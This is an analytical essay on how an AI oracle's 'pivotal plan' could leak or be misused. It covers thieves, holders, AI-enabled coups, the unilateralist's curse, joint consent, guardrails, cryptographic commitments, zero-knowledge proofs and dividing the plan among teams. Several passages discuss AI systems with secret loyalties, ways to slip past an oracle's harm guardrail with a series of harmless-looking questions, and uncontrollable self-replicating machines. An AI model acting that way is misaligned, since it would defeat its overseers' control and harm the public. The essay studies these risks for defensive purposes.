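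So the trial's results are consistent with anything from slight harm to a fairly large benefit. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further through the work, and had more members succeed than the other group did on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

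### Why written answers may not help at the bench

Test questions usually come from an expert who has already identified the problem. In a laboratory, novices have to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the gap, along with participants' limited skill at using AI. Text is also a poor way to teach manual skills, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

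Bench work also requires several steps in a row to succeed. A novice with a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right. If AI help raised the chance for each step to 95%, the overall chance would rise to 60%, but a single step that the AI could not help with might undo most of that gain.

Some participants failed because they used the wrong materials or method, not because they lacked practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, which required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them together. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a choice and a method that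 could have worked. Lack of practical skill had looked like the main obstacle because only 12 people made the right product.

Counting only the 29 people who made workable choices raises the apparent success rate at the bench from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). Those 29 may have been more skilled than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with correct choices. But the AI models gave a lot of wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A correct plan from an honest oracle wouldn't contain those mistakes either. Even with workable choices, though, 17 of the 29 failed.

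The first thief to get a closely guarded pivotal plan would probably be an intelligence service rather than a novice, and it could hand the plan to experienced scientists with good laboratories. The trials are more relevant if the plan later spreads to smaller groups. They suggest that many of those groups would fail to carry out a plan involving difficult biology, even with help from 2025 AI models. Nobody has run a comparable trial with the much better models of late 2026.

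### Code runs at once, but machines need factories

If the plan is an exploit, a thief could use it very soon after stealing it, because someone else has already found the flaw and written the code. Criminals and states reused EternalBlue within weeks of its leak. AI can help with the remaining work. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, novices who completed a hacking challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, although the difference was not statistically significant. Half of the participants with AI had some requests refused, but a thief running a model without safeguards would not face those refusals.

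Even a digital plan might not work straight away. Code for stopping AI training at one company could depend on how that company set up its computers, and a thief who wanted to attack a hospital would have to learn how the hospital's systems worked. But the thief could do most of that work at a desk, without buying unusual equipment.

A physical plan would take far longer. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Dennis in the CIA's journal, lists some of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including uranium or plutonium, several kinds of scientist, processing plants, money, institutions able to manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test the device. Each item takes time to acquire, and foreign governments may notice the purchases. The owners might therefore finish their act long before the thief was ready, but the thief would still end up with a dangerous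 capability.

Self-replicating machines would partly escape these limits, because one working machine could produce the rest. A thief might then prefer to steal a machine instead of the file. The Stepnogorsk plant had samples of living bacteria, which also copy themselves, but its staff struggled for years to make a weapon from them because that took much more than growing the bacteria. The GPU-melting machines would already be the finished weapon.

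Access to an automated laboratory could also reduce the skill a thief needs. In November 2026, scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) notes that people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. A thief using such a laboratory would still need someone to supply it.

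### A plan that needs an AI to keep thinking

Some people doubt that an oracle could write down a complete pivotal plan, arguing that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to specify every action in advance. If events could go in any of three ways at each of 20 points in a plan, a document that covered every case would need 3²⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion. A person or an AI can avoid this by waiting to see what happens and then working out what to do next.

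According to this argument, an oracle asked for a pivotal plan could respond in only four ways.

- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of time or memory.
- It gives a plan that includes running another AI, which makes decisions as events unfold.
- It asks its owners to keep reporting what has happened, and tells them only the next move each time.

The first two are useless, and the last two need an AI that keeps working while people carry out the plan. In the standard example, no oracle could give a chess beginner a list of moves before the game and expect it to beat a world champion, because the right move depends on what the champion does.

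Critics reply that a plan does not have to cover everything. A short book of chess principles might let a beginner beat another beginner, and an AI might find some regularity that makes a fixed set of instructions work against a stronger player. The main disagreement is over whether a pivotal act could be simple enough for such a plan. Proponents of the original argument grant that a fixed plan might be enough for some hard problems, perhaps even curing cancer, if it allowed for a vast amount of trial and error, but they know of no pivotal act that looks as easy as that.

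Even a plan without many branches would benefit from an AI that could respond to setbacks. Suppose a plan has 40 steps, each with a 98% chance of working as written. The chance that all of them work is about 45%. If the owners can consult the oracle after a failed step and retry it once with the same odds, the chance rises to about 98%. This assumes that failures are independent, easy to notice and possible to repair, so the real benefit would be smaller. A thief with only the document would still have a 45% chance, unless they could solve the problems themselves.

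A thief with a comparable AI would not be stuck. The AI might not even need to be as good as the oracle, since the oracle has already found the main idea. If the best open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones, many thieves could have a good enough model before long. The UK's AI Security Institute has begun testing a similar ability. Its *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited information. The institute expects agents to get better at this, which could undermine safeguards that rely on keeping part of a tool secret.

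The owners could also make the stolen copy complete by accident. If the plan called for running a particular AI and they stored that AI's weights with the instructions, a thief could copy both, though the weights would take much longer.

If the oracle supplied only one move at a time, there would be no complete plan to steal. A thief who broke in halfway through would find a record of past moves, which might reveal the main idea but not how to finish. Continued access to the oracle would be much more useful to the thief than that record.

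## Could the plan's own holders be the danger?

The rightful holders of a pivotal plan are the people best placed to misuse it, because they already have the laboratory, staff and oracle that a thief would struggle to get. They certainly have the plan and can probably carry it out, so the risk depends almost entirely on what they choose to do.

When the owners ask for the plan, they may sincerely mean to follow it. But people change their minds, companies change their directors, and a government can take over a project or give its staff new orders. A single employee can also act against everyone else's wishes, as the Trenchant insider did. Nobody has held a pivotal plan, so we have to judge this danger from argument, invented numbers and a few historical analogies.

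### An oracle that works as intended

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns that people could misuse an oracle even if it worked exactly as intended. It would be a source of immense power and might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. That power might be illegitimate, and the operator might not use it for the common good.

An oracle is the easiest of the three to confine, which makes it look the safest. But it leaves every decision to whoever asks the questions, and that person might be corrupt or foolish. Bostrom notes that developers could instead build a sovereign that gave nobody special influence and resisted later attempts to hijack it. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, lists dependence on a single human as one reason the order of safety is less obvious than it seems. A sovereign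 with the wrong goals might be impossible to stop, however, and Bostrom leaves the ranking open.

He also suggests that the oracle refuse to answer if it predicts a catastrophe by some rough criteria. This might stop an operator from learning how to destroy a city. It would help less against an operator who wanted to rule a city as a dictator, because the operator may be the one who decides whether a dictatorship counts as a catastrophe.

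### From stopping rivals to ruling them

A pivotal plan has to work against AI projects that governments own or protect. Anyone who can shut those projects down against a government's will can also extort that government by threatening to do so. They could do this without changing the plan's targets, because many of the chips that train AI also run services that companies and armies rely on.

A company could use the same capability more quietly, spoiling a competitor's training run for a few weeks and making the damage look like a fault. That could be worth a lot of money, and the staff who did it could tell themselves they were slowing down a reckless rival.

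Coercion doesn't always work, though. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and 1949 even though only the United States had the atomic bomb, probably in part because a threat to kill huge numbers of people over a limited dispute is hard to believe. A threat to switch off a data centre is much easier to believe, so a plan against computers might be a better tool for blackmail than the bomb was. But a company that threatened a powerful state would also have to survive the response, which sceptics of pivotal acts have pointed out could be a police search or a missile strike.

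The temptation might last for years, because melting every GPU would not stop people from making new ones, and somebody would have to keep enforcing the ban. Some sceptics conclude that the team would have to defeat or win over the world's governments and, in effect, become a world government itself. Defenders of the idea have suggested machines that remain active and keep destroying GPUs without anyone directing them. This would remove the risk of corrupt enforcers, but perhaps nobody could stop the machines if they did something unexpected.

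### Coups with fewer accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. They start from the fact that would-be dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI can do their jobs, leaders may no longer need their cooperation.

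Davidson and colleagues identify three features of advanced AI that would make a coup easier, and a pivotal plan could involve all of them.

Leaders could have exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as weapons design, strategic planning or hacking. This risk most closely matches that of a pivotal plan that works by force, because such a plan is useful to its owners mainly while others lack the capability. An outsider could not easily tell whether a group was keeping the plan secret for everyone's safety or preparing a coup.

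AI systems could also be openly loyal to the people at the top of an organisation. A plan that needed thousands of engineers would give each of them a chance to object. If AI agents and automated laboratories did most of the work, a few leaders might be able to carry out the plan, or change its target, without asking anyone.

The third danger is secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve its users but secretly works for someone else. An honest oracle would presumably have no such loyalty. But an insider could alter the scaffolding, the code around the Predictor that proposes designs, to favour plans that left the insider in control. If the plan required running another AI, that AI could also have a secret loyalty.

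Their proposed safeguards include rules against using AI for coups, models that refuse to help with one, audits for secret loyalties, and security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with models. They also want several parties to have access to the most powerful capabilities.

Most of these safeguards would be fairly easy to apply to a pivotal plan. For example, auditors could check the oracle's code without seeing its answers. Shared access is harder, because each new party might leak the plan, and the plan might not work against a party that already knew it. The owners would have to decide whether to share the plan with people who could restrain them, when those same people might well be able to stop them from carrying it out.

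### Bengio's change of emphasis

Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was "probably even more likely" than loss of control. He thought such a regime would be harder to remove than twentieth-century dictatorships. Its rulers could use AI to watch everyone, shape public opinion, find and kill opponents, and develop weapons to destroy countries that disagreed with them.

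He gave no probability for either outcome. He changed the order because he now saw a technical way to avoid unintended loss of control, so the new ranking does not show that he thinks dictatorship has become more likely. The ranking also depends on the Scientist AI, or something like it, working and arriving in time. It is still relevant to an oracle's owners, because if their system is honest and has no goals of its own, people are the main remaining danger.

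Bengio wants control over very strong AI to be spread out instead of held by one or two companies or governments. Under the simplest treaty he would accept, countries that develop advanced AI would do so safely, share the benefits, and not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. A group of countries could start without waiting for the rest of the world.

Forcing every other country to stop its AI projects looks like domination, whatever the motive. Owners who carried out a pivotal plan alone would therefore probably break the treaty's second term, even if they were trying to uphold the first. A coalition acting against a member that broke the safety rules would have a better case, although countries outside the coalition might not accept it.

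### When one holder can act alone

Well-meaning holders can be dangerous too. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everybody. Each member can take some action alone and judges independently whether it would do good. If the action is in fact harmful, most of them may see that, but the harm is done if even one member misjudges it and acts. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that somebody will make this mistake.

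The calculation is the same as for several thieves with a leaked plan. If ten holders each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly using the plan, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The group is especially reckless even though no single holder is, because its most optimistic member decides for everyone.

Publishing the plan, or giving it to a friendly government, would be a unilateral action too. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which in their account set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists made the same discovery, so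 his silence might not have changed much, but his case shows that a holder who has resolved to stay silent can abandon that resolve when a rival seems close. The holders of a pivotal plan would expect to have a close rival from the start.

Thoughtful holders can reduce the problem without talking to each other. Before acting, each can ask why nobody else has acted, and consider that they may be the person who has overestimated the benefits most. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true value of the action is −1, so it does harm. If four people each act whenever their own estimate is above zero, there is about a 50% chance that somebody acts. The best rule for four people in this case is to act only if the estimate is above 1, which lowers the chance of a wrong action to about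 9%. But the rule also lowers the chance that somebody takes an action whose true value is +1, from nearly 100% to about 94%.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse need not affect a group whose members behave rationally. This is encouraging if the plan's holders know roughly how many others there are and trust one another's judgement, but less so if each believes that the rest are cowards or have been bought.

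There is also a historical objection to telling people to conform. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. People who defied the majority have often turned out to be right. However, a society can usually recover from a maverick's bad idea, but it might not recover from a pivotal act that went wrong. A holder could also defy the others by refusing to take part or by warning the public about a coup, and that kind of defiance might be very useful.

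### What joint consent buys

The owners could require several holders to agree before anyone uses the plan. This greatly reduces the chance of acting wrongly, but it also lets one mistaken person block an action that everyone needs. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem in reverse, and mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

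Suppose each of the ten holders has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing if using the plan would be right and, as before, a 5% chance of wrongly agreeing if using it would be wrong.

| Holders who must agree | Chance of acting when it is wrong | Chance of acting when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 40% | Almost 100% |
| Any two | 9% | Almost 100% |
| Any six | About 3 in a million | 99.8% |
| All ten | About 1 in 10 trillion | 35% |

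Requiring two people instead of one removes most of the risk and adds almost no missed opportunities. If all ten are required, the group would probably fail to act when it should. Requiring a majority keeps both the risk and the number of missed opportunities low.

The tiny probabilities are underestimates, because real holders would share many of their mistakes. They would have the same employer, read the same intelligence reports and consult the same oracle. If there were a 2% chance that a false report of a rival's progress convinced all ten at once, no voting rule could bring the chance of wrongly acting below 2%. Holders from different organisations or countries would probably share fewer mistakes, but they would find it harder to agree.

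A voting rule also doesn't restrain a holder who has a complete copy of the plan and can use it alone. If the plan is an exploit, one person with a laptop may be able to carry it out. If the plan is for a machine that needs a specialised factory, the people who run the factory already have something like a veto, at least until AI can replace them. So joint consent is hardest to enforce for the plans that a thief could most easily carry out.

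### The price in time and secrecy

People cannot give meaningful consent to a plan they do not understand. *Superintelligence 15* notes that human oversight of a genie could become prohibitively slow if somebody had to understand every decision fully. A pivotal plan might need only one big decision, but the people approving it could want weeks to study the file and question the oracle. Some of that discussion might be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues observe that sharing information is a poor way to settle a disagreement about whether to share it.

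The invented leak and rediscovery rates used earlier give a rough idea of how much oversight and delay would reduce the chance of keeping the plan secret. With a 1% leak rate per holder per year and three rival systems looking for the same plan, ten holders have a 92% chance of keeping it secret for one month. Adding 40 people to oversee them lowers that chance to 89%. Taking three months instead of one, with only the original ten holders, lowers it to 78%.

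On these figures, slow overseers are a bigger problem than numerous ones, because rivals keep searching while the overseers deliberate. This would change if each overseer were much more likely to leak than the original holders. Politicians and foreign officials might be, but their consent would also do the most to make the act legitimate.

The plan's holders could save time by agreeing in advance on the conditions for acting, such as proof that a rival was about to train a system above some level of capability. But rivals who learned of these conditions would know what to hide, and the holders would still have to decide whether the evidence met them.

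### Rivals who only suspect

A plan can cause violence before anybody uses it. Bostrom calls one form of this a knowing-too-much hazard, where having certain information makes a person a target. His example comes from the death of Stalin's wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, in 1932. She had apparently killed herself, but the official cause was appendicitis. Two doctors who had refused to sign the false certificate were later executed after a trial that was supposedly about something else.

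People who knew a pivotal plan would have similar reasons to be afraid. A foreign intelligence service might try to kidnap or blackmail them, and their own government might not let them resign or travel. Rivals would not need to be sure that the plan existed. A laboratory that suddenly moved its best staff to a guarded site and stopped them from publishing would attract suspicion, even if it had only asked its oracle about cancer.

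In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI would lead its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and escalate to attacks on power supplies or strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter every state from making such a bid. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities, and let each other see more of what they are doing.

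Critics doubt that this would work as deterrence. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need clearer agreement on what triggers an attack, and would have to detect those triggers early enough to respond. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also loose, because nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas here the sabotage has to come first, often on uncertain evidence.

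A pivotal plan makes both problems worse. Satellites can detect a huge data centre under construction, but not somebody asking an oracle a question. Once the oracle has answered, bombing the data centre may achieve very little, because the plan could already be on a portable drive. A rival that wanted to prevent the plan would have to attack before anybody asked the question, when it had the least evidence that anybody intended to. A later attack might persuade the owners to use the plan at once, before they lost the ability.

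Even a slight suspicion that a rival had a pivotal plan might be enough to make sabotage worthwhile for a government. Suppose, using invented figures, that the government would lose 100 units if the rival used such a plan against it. Sabotage would do the government 10 units of harm, through retaliation and other damage, and would have a 50% chance of preventing the loss. Sabotage would then be worthwhile whenever the government thought there was more than a 20% chance that the rival had such a plan and would use it, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. A government that expected sabotage to start a nuclear war would estimate the harm as far higher and might never attack.

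### Does the intention alone do harm?

Some opponents of pivotal acts think that the damage begins as soon as a laboratory decides that it will one day shut the others down by force. It would have to hire people who could tolerate being enemies of almost everyone else in their field, and other institutions would stop trusting it. As the laboratory grew, its staff would turn their "us against the world" attitude on each other and start to see colleagues with doubts as traitors. If the team obtained a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before anybody could stop them.

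The intention would also be hard to hide, because staff leave and talk. Competitors who heard about it would have reason to fear for their property and perhaps their lives. They might race harder and take more risks with safety, which is the behaviour the pivotal act was supposed to end. By this argument, the intention alone could make an AI catastrophe more likely, even if the plan never leaked or was never produced.

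The evidence for this is thin, since no leading laboratory openly has such a policy. But the steps are plausible, and the early history of nuclear weapons is a partial parallel. Fear of a German bomb helped to start the Allied project, which continued after Germany was defeated.

Defenders reply that critics list the problems with acting alone without comparing it to the alternatives. They argue that if rivals remain free to build dangerous AI, everyone may die, and that persuading all the major governments to act together could be far harder than doing the job alone. One defender thought that aiming to act alone improved the odds of success by several orders of magnitude, even allowing for hostile reactions. He pointed out that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although its danger is much easier to understand than that of AI. Opponents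 answer that defenders are still judging only the act itself and neglecting the years of fear and racing before it. They would rather show governments evidence of the danger and let them take part in the response.

The disagreement depends largely on how high the risk already is. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30% if nobody attempts a pivotal act. An attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding and removing the danger, but a failed attempt causes conflict that raises the chance of catastrophe. The attempt then reduces the overall risk only if the chance of catastrophe after a failure is below 50%, since 0.6 × 50% = 30%. Someone who puts the original risk at 80% should favour the attempt even if failure would make catastrophe certain, because the overall risk would then be 60%.

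That calculation assumes that a successful act ends the danger. Suppose successful holders have a one in four chance of setting up a lasting dictatorship, and that this would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. This adds 0.4 × 25%, or 10 percentage points, to the attempt's risk. The person who started at 30% should then support the attempt only if a failure would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe to no more than about 33%, which leaves almost no room for the increase that opponents expect from fear and racing.

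## Can a plan be checked and used without spreading it?

Joint consent protects people from a bad decision only if those who give it understand the plan, and everyone who understands the plan could leak it. Carrying out the plan creates the same risk, because engineers can't build a machine from blueprints they have never seen. The owners would therefore want to check and use the plan while showing it to as few people as possible.

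There are methods for doing this with other kinds of secret. Nobody has tried them on a pivotal plan, so the evidence comes by analogy from software flaws, quantum computing, the atomic bomb and biology. (A plan's text might also manipulate its reviewers, but that is a separate problem from disclosure.)

### Asking the oracle whether to answer

The earliest chance to stop a plan from spreading comes before anyone has read it. In the Scientist AI design, this is the job of the guardrail, which compares the predicted odds of harm with and without the answer. The designers choose the harmful event, H, and describe it in ordinary language. The comparison uses log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

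excess = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

Under Bengio and colleagues' rule, the system withholds the answer if the excess meets or exceeds a threshold that the designers set. A threshold of 0.69, for example, would block any answer that at least doubled the odds of harm, since ln 2 is about 0.69.

Suppose H is a catastrophe that somebody causes with a leaked pivotal plan or a similar weapon. The Predictor gives H a probability of 5% if the oracle releases the plan and 1% if it doesn't, since somebody might invent such a weapon anyway. The excess in log-odds is −2.944 − (−4.595) = +1.65, so the guardrail withholds the plan.

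Now suppose H is a catastrophe caused by a rival's AI, with a probability of 10% if the owners get the plan and 20% if they don't. The excess is −2.197 − (−1.386) = −0.81, so the guardrail releases the plan.

Both calculations could describe the same plan. The table adds two cases in which H covers both kinds of catastrophe, and it treats the two kinds as independent. In the last row, the Predictor forecasts that rivals will be careful, so its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 1% with the plan and 2% without it.

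| What counts as harm | If released | If withheld | Excess log-odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the plan or a similar weapon | 5% | 1% | +1.65 | Withhold |
| AI catastrophe | 10% | 20% | −0.81 | Release |
| Either, with reckless rivals | 14.5% | 20.8% | −0.44 | Release |
| Either, with careful rivals | 6.0% | 3.0% | +0.72 | Withhold |

The verdict depends on which harms the designers count, including whether they count leaks, and on what the Predictor expects rivals to do. The figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues do not say how their rule would treat a pivotal plan. But they warn that the rule assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding is itself risky, as the owners of a pivotal plan believe it is.

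Because the rule compares odds, it also allows larger increases in risk when the Predictor already assigns a higher probability to harm from AI. With a threshold of 0.69, an answer could raise the probability of harm from 1% to almost 2%, or from 20% to almost 33%.

A different choice of H could block nearly every pivotal plan. One example Bengio and colleagues give is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor. A plan that let one company shut down all its rivals would probably qualify, even if the company had good intentions.

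The owners might also get the plan by asking a long series of questions that each looked fairly harmless. If twenty answers each added 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, all of them would pass, but together they could raise the probability of harm from 1% to about 7%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable answers could add up in this way, and mention a risk budget for the whole series as one remedy.

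A more basic objection is that a model can't see who is asking or why. A security engineer and a saboteur could ask the same question about how to disable a data centre. The Predictor's only information about the user is the context supplied by the surrounding code, and someone who controlled that code could supply a false one. The operators could check each user's identity, but that would not reveal the user's intentions, just as knowing who Peter Williams was did not reveal his to Trenchant.

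### Committing to a secret

If the guardrail releases the plan, its owners may want to prove later that they had it on a certain date, without showing it to anyone now. They could do this with a cryptographic commitment, using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. In practice, nobody can work out the file from the string or find a different file with the same string. The owners publish the plan's string, and if they ever release the plan, anyone can check that the two match.

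Anthropic has done this with software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the company had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, and that developers had yet to fix more than 99% of all the flaws it found. They published hashes of documents describing some of the flaws and exploits, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. They also pointed out that a hash proves nothing about what a file contains, so the files could be empty.

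Somebody had to look at the flaws to find out whether they were real. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 commitments on its public disclosure page. Its models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those valid. Anthropic said that human review limited the pace. It had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who to its knowledge had fixed 629. Outsiders therefore had more than 4,400 reports of flaws with no known fix, although some of those reports may have been mistaken.

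The commitments kept the details from the public, but checking and fixing the flaws still meant showing those details to many more people. The owners of a pivotal plan would have the same problem if they wanted outside experts to assess it.

A commitment would be more useful for detecting changes. If overseers approved a version of the plan and kept its hash, the people carrying out the plan could confirm that nobody had altered the target since. A commitment could also help in a dispute like the one over the Navier–Stokes equations by proving that one side had a result before a certain date, though it would not show whether the other side had copied it.

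### Google's hidden circuits

A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a commitment by showing that a secret has some property, such as solving a particular problem, without revealing the secret.

Google tried this in March 2026 with an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic. The attack needs a far larger quantum computer than anyone has built. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that the attack would take fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine. That was nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates.

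Google's researchers had previously published designs like this in full, but this time they withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations that the computer would run. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explained that they didn't want to give criminals a roadmap. But they also didn't want to announce a threat without evidence, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and an unsupported claim could itself do damage.

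The proof covered the most expensive step of the attack and worked roughly as follows.

1. The team published a hash of the secret circuit.
2. A checking program generated about 9,000 random test inputs from the circuit itself, which made it hard for the team to choose easy ones.
3. The program ran the circuit on every input, checked the answers, and confirmed that the circuit was no larger than the team had stated.
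4. Cryptographic software produced a short proof that all this had happened, which anyone could verify without seeing the circuit.

Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof gave away two facts about their method, but said that neither would surprise experts.

The checking program turned out to have bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) recounts how a researcher at the security company used them to produce a false proof of a better circuit, which passed Google's verification. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But people who rely on such a proof still have to trust the software behind it. If a similar bug went unnoticed, a group could appear to prove that it had a pivotal plan when it had none, and use this to frighten its rivals.

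Google's secret lasted about two months. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented a design that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, was not surprised. He explained in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that Google's team had described a key technique in an earlier paper on a different problem, and that Schrottenloher had made the connection.

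*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved a circuit for the same step. Each entry's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of resource-intensive operations, with lower scores being better. By 26 July, the best entry scored less than half as much as Google's circuit. Long and colleagues caution that this comparison is rough because the two circuits handle their inputs differently.

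Gidney says the contest resulted directly from Google's paper. He had expected the secret to get out even without the earlier publication, because announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem and shows them a solution exists. He now thinks his team should simply publish such work.

The timing supports Gidney. He found the improvement about a year before he wrote his account in June 2026. Nobody else published an equivalent while Google stayed silent, but somebody did within about two months of the announcement. This is only one case, and the earlier paper made the secret unusually easy to guess. A pivotal plan that used a completely new idea might stay secret longer.

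### Why proof of a plan is not proof of safety

A zero-knowledge proof can only cover something that a program can check. Google's program could calculate the right answer for each test and compare it with the circuit's answer. A pivotal plan can't be checked this way, because no program can carry it out and measure how the world responds.

The owners might be able to prove part of what the plan claims, for instance that an exploit takes control of a copy of a certain operating system. That would show the exploit was powerful, but an overseer would also want to know whether it would spare hospitals and how foreign governments would react. To prove that the plan was safe, someone would first have to define "safe" precisely enough for a program to test.

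Passing many tests can also leave too much risk. A circuit that failed on one in 3,000 random inputs would have about a 5% chance of passing 9,000 tests. That error rate hardly matters for the quantum attack, which can tolerate occasional errors. But if the stopping mechanism in a self-replicating machine failed once in every 3,000 machines, the machines that didn't stop could keep copying themselves.

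A public proof would itself be an idea hazard, and a worse one than a rumour, because rivals could be sure that the capability existed. It would also identify the people who had it. Gidney calls this the rubber-hose problem, after the practice of beating people until they reveal their secrets. Showing the proof only to a few overseers would help, but with the kind of proof Google used, an overseer who leaked it would give everyone else the same certainty. Some older kinds of proof use a live exchange that convinces only the person taking part. That person could still tell others, but those others would have to trust the person's word.

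Another technique lets two parties compare secrets without revealing either one. The Secure DNA Project, which the MIT Media Lab launched in 2019, uses it to check DNA orders against a database of dangerous sequences. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that both the order and the database stay encrypted, so the customer's design stays private and nobody can search the database for weapons. Owners whose plan involved DNA could use such a check, but the DNA for a new kind of machine might not match anything in the database, and the company that made the DNA would still need to know the sequence.

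### Short answers about a hidden plan

If the oracle is honest, reviewers could question it about a plan none of them had read. They could ask whether the plan would kill anyone, or whether its machines could destroy anything other than GPUs, and allow the oracle to answer only "yes" or "no".

This would be a version of the low-bandwidth oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed. One way to make its list of permitted answers is to estimate the minimum length of a harmful message and allow only shorter ones. They meant it to prevent manipulation rather than leaks, but short answers also limit how much information a spy could steal.

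The protection weakens as the answers accumulate. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and twenty about a million. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn similarly about manipulation. Suppose any five-bit message is safe, but the answer to a question takes ten bits. The builders might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. The combined answer might be unsafe even though each half is safe by itself.

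Counting bits can also understate how much an answer reveals. A single "yes" when asked whether self-replicating machines could stop every AI project would be valuable to a rival. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking an oracle which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. Picking one project from a list of 1,024 would take only ten bits, but a rival laboratory could use the answer to decide what to work on for years.

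Reviewers would also learn only about the dangers they thought to ask about. If nobody asked about pacemakers, the reviewers wouldn't find out that the machines destroyed them, but a doctor who read the whole plan might notice.

The method is even less useful for carrying out the plan. A ten-megabyte file contains 80 million bits, and the people who build the machine need most of them.

### Dividing the plan among teams

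The owners could give each team only the part of the plan it needed. General Groves ran most of the Manhattan Project this way. More than 100,000 people worked on the project, and most did not know they were helping to make an atomic bomb.

Los Alamos was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed one another's work, because he thought they needed to talk across groups to solve the design problems. Groves disliked the meetings but tolerated them. Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, could describe the whole bomb to his Soviet contacts.

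Keeping people ignorant was dangerous in other ways. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a colleague from Los Alamos visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and found workers storing the material in a way that risked an accidental chain reaction. Nobody had told them what it was for. The army eventually let Feynman explain the danger to the plant's staff. A team building part of a GPU-melting machine could make a similar mistake if it didn't know what the other parts did.

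Dividing a plan among teams could greatly reduce the chance that all of it leaks. At the leak rate used earlier, 1% per holder per year, a plan known in full to 50 people has about a 39% chance of leaking within a year. If the owners instead divide it into five parts and give each part to a different team of ten, each part has about a 9.6% chance of leaking. If the leaks are independent, the chance that all five parts leak in the same year is only about 1 in 125,000.

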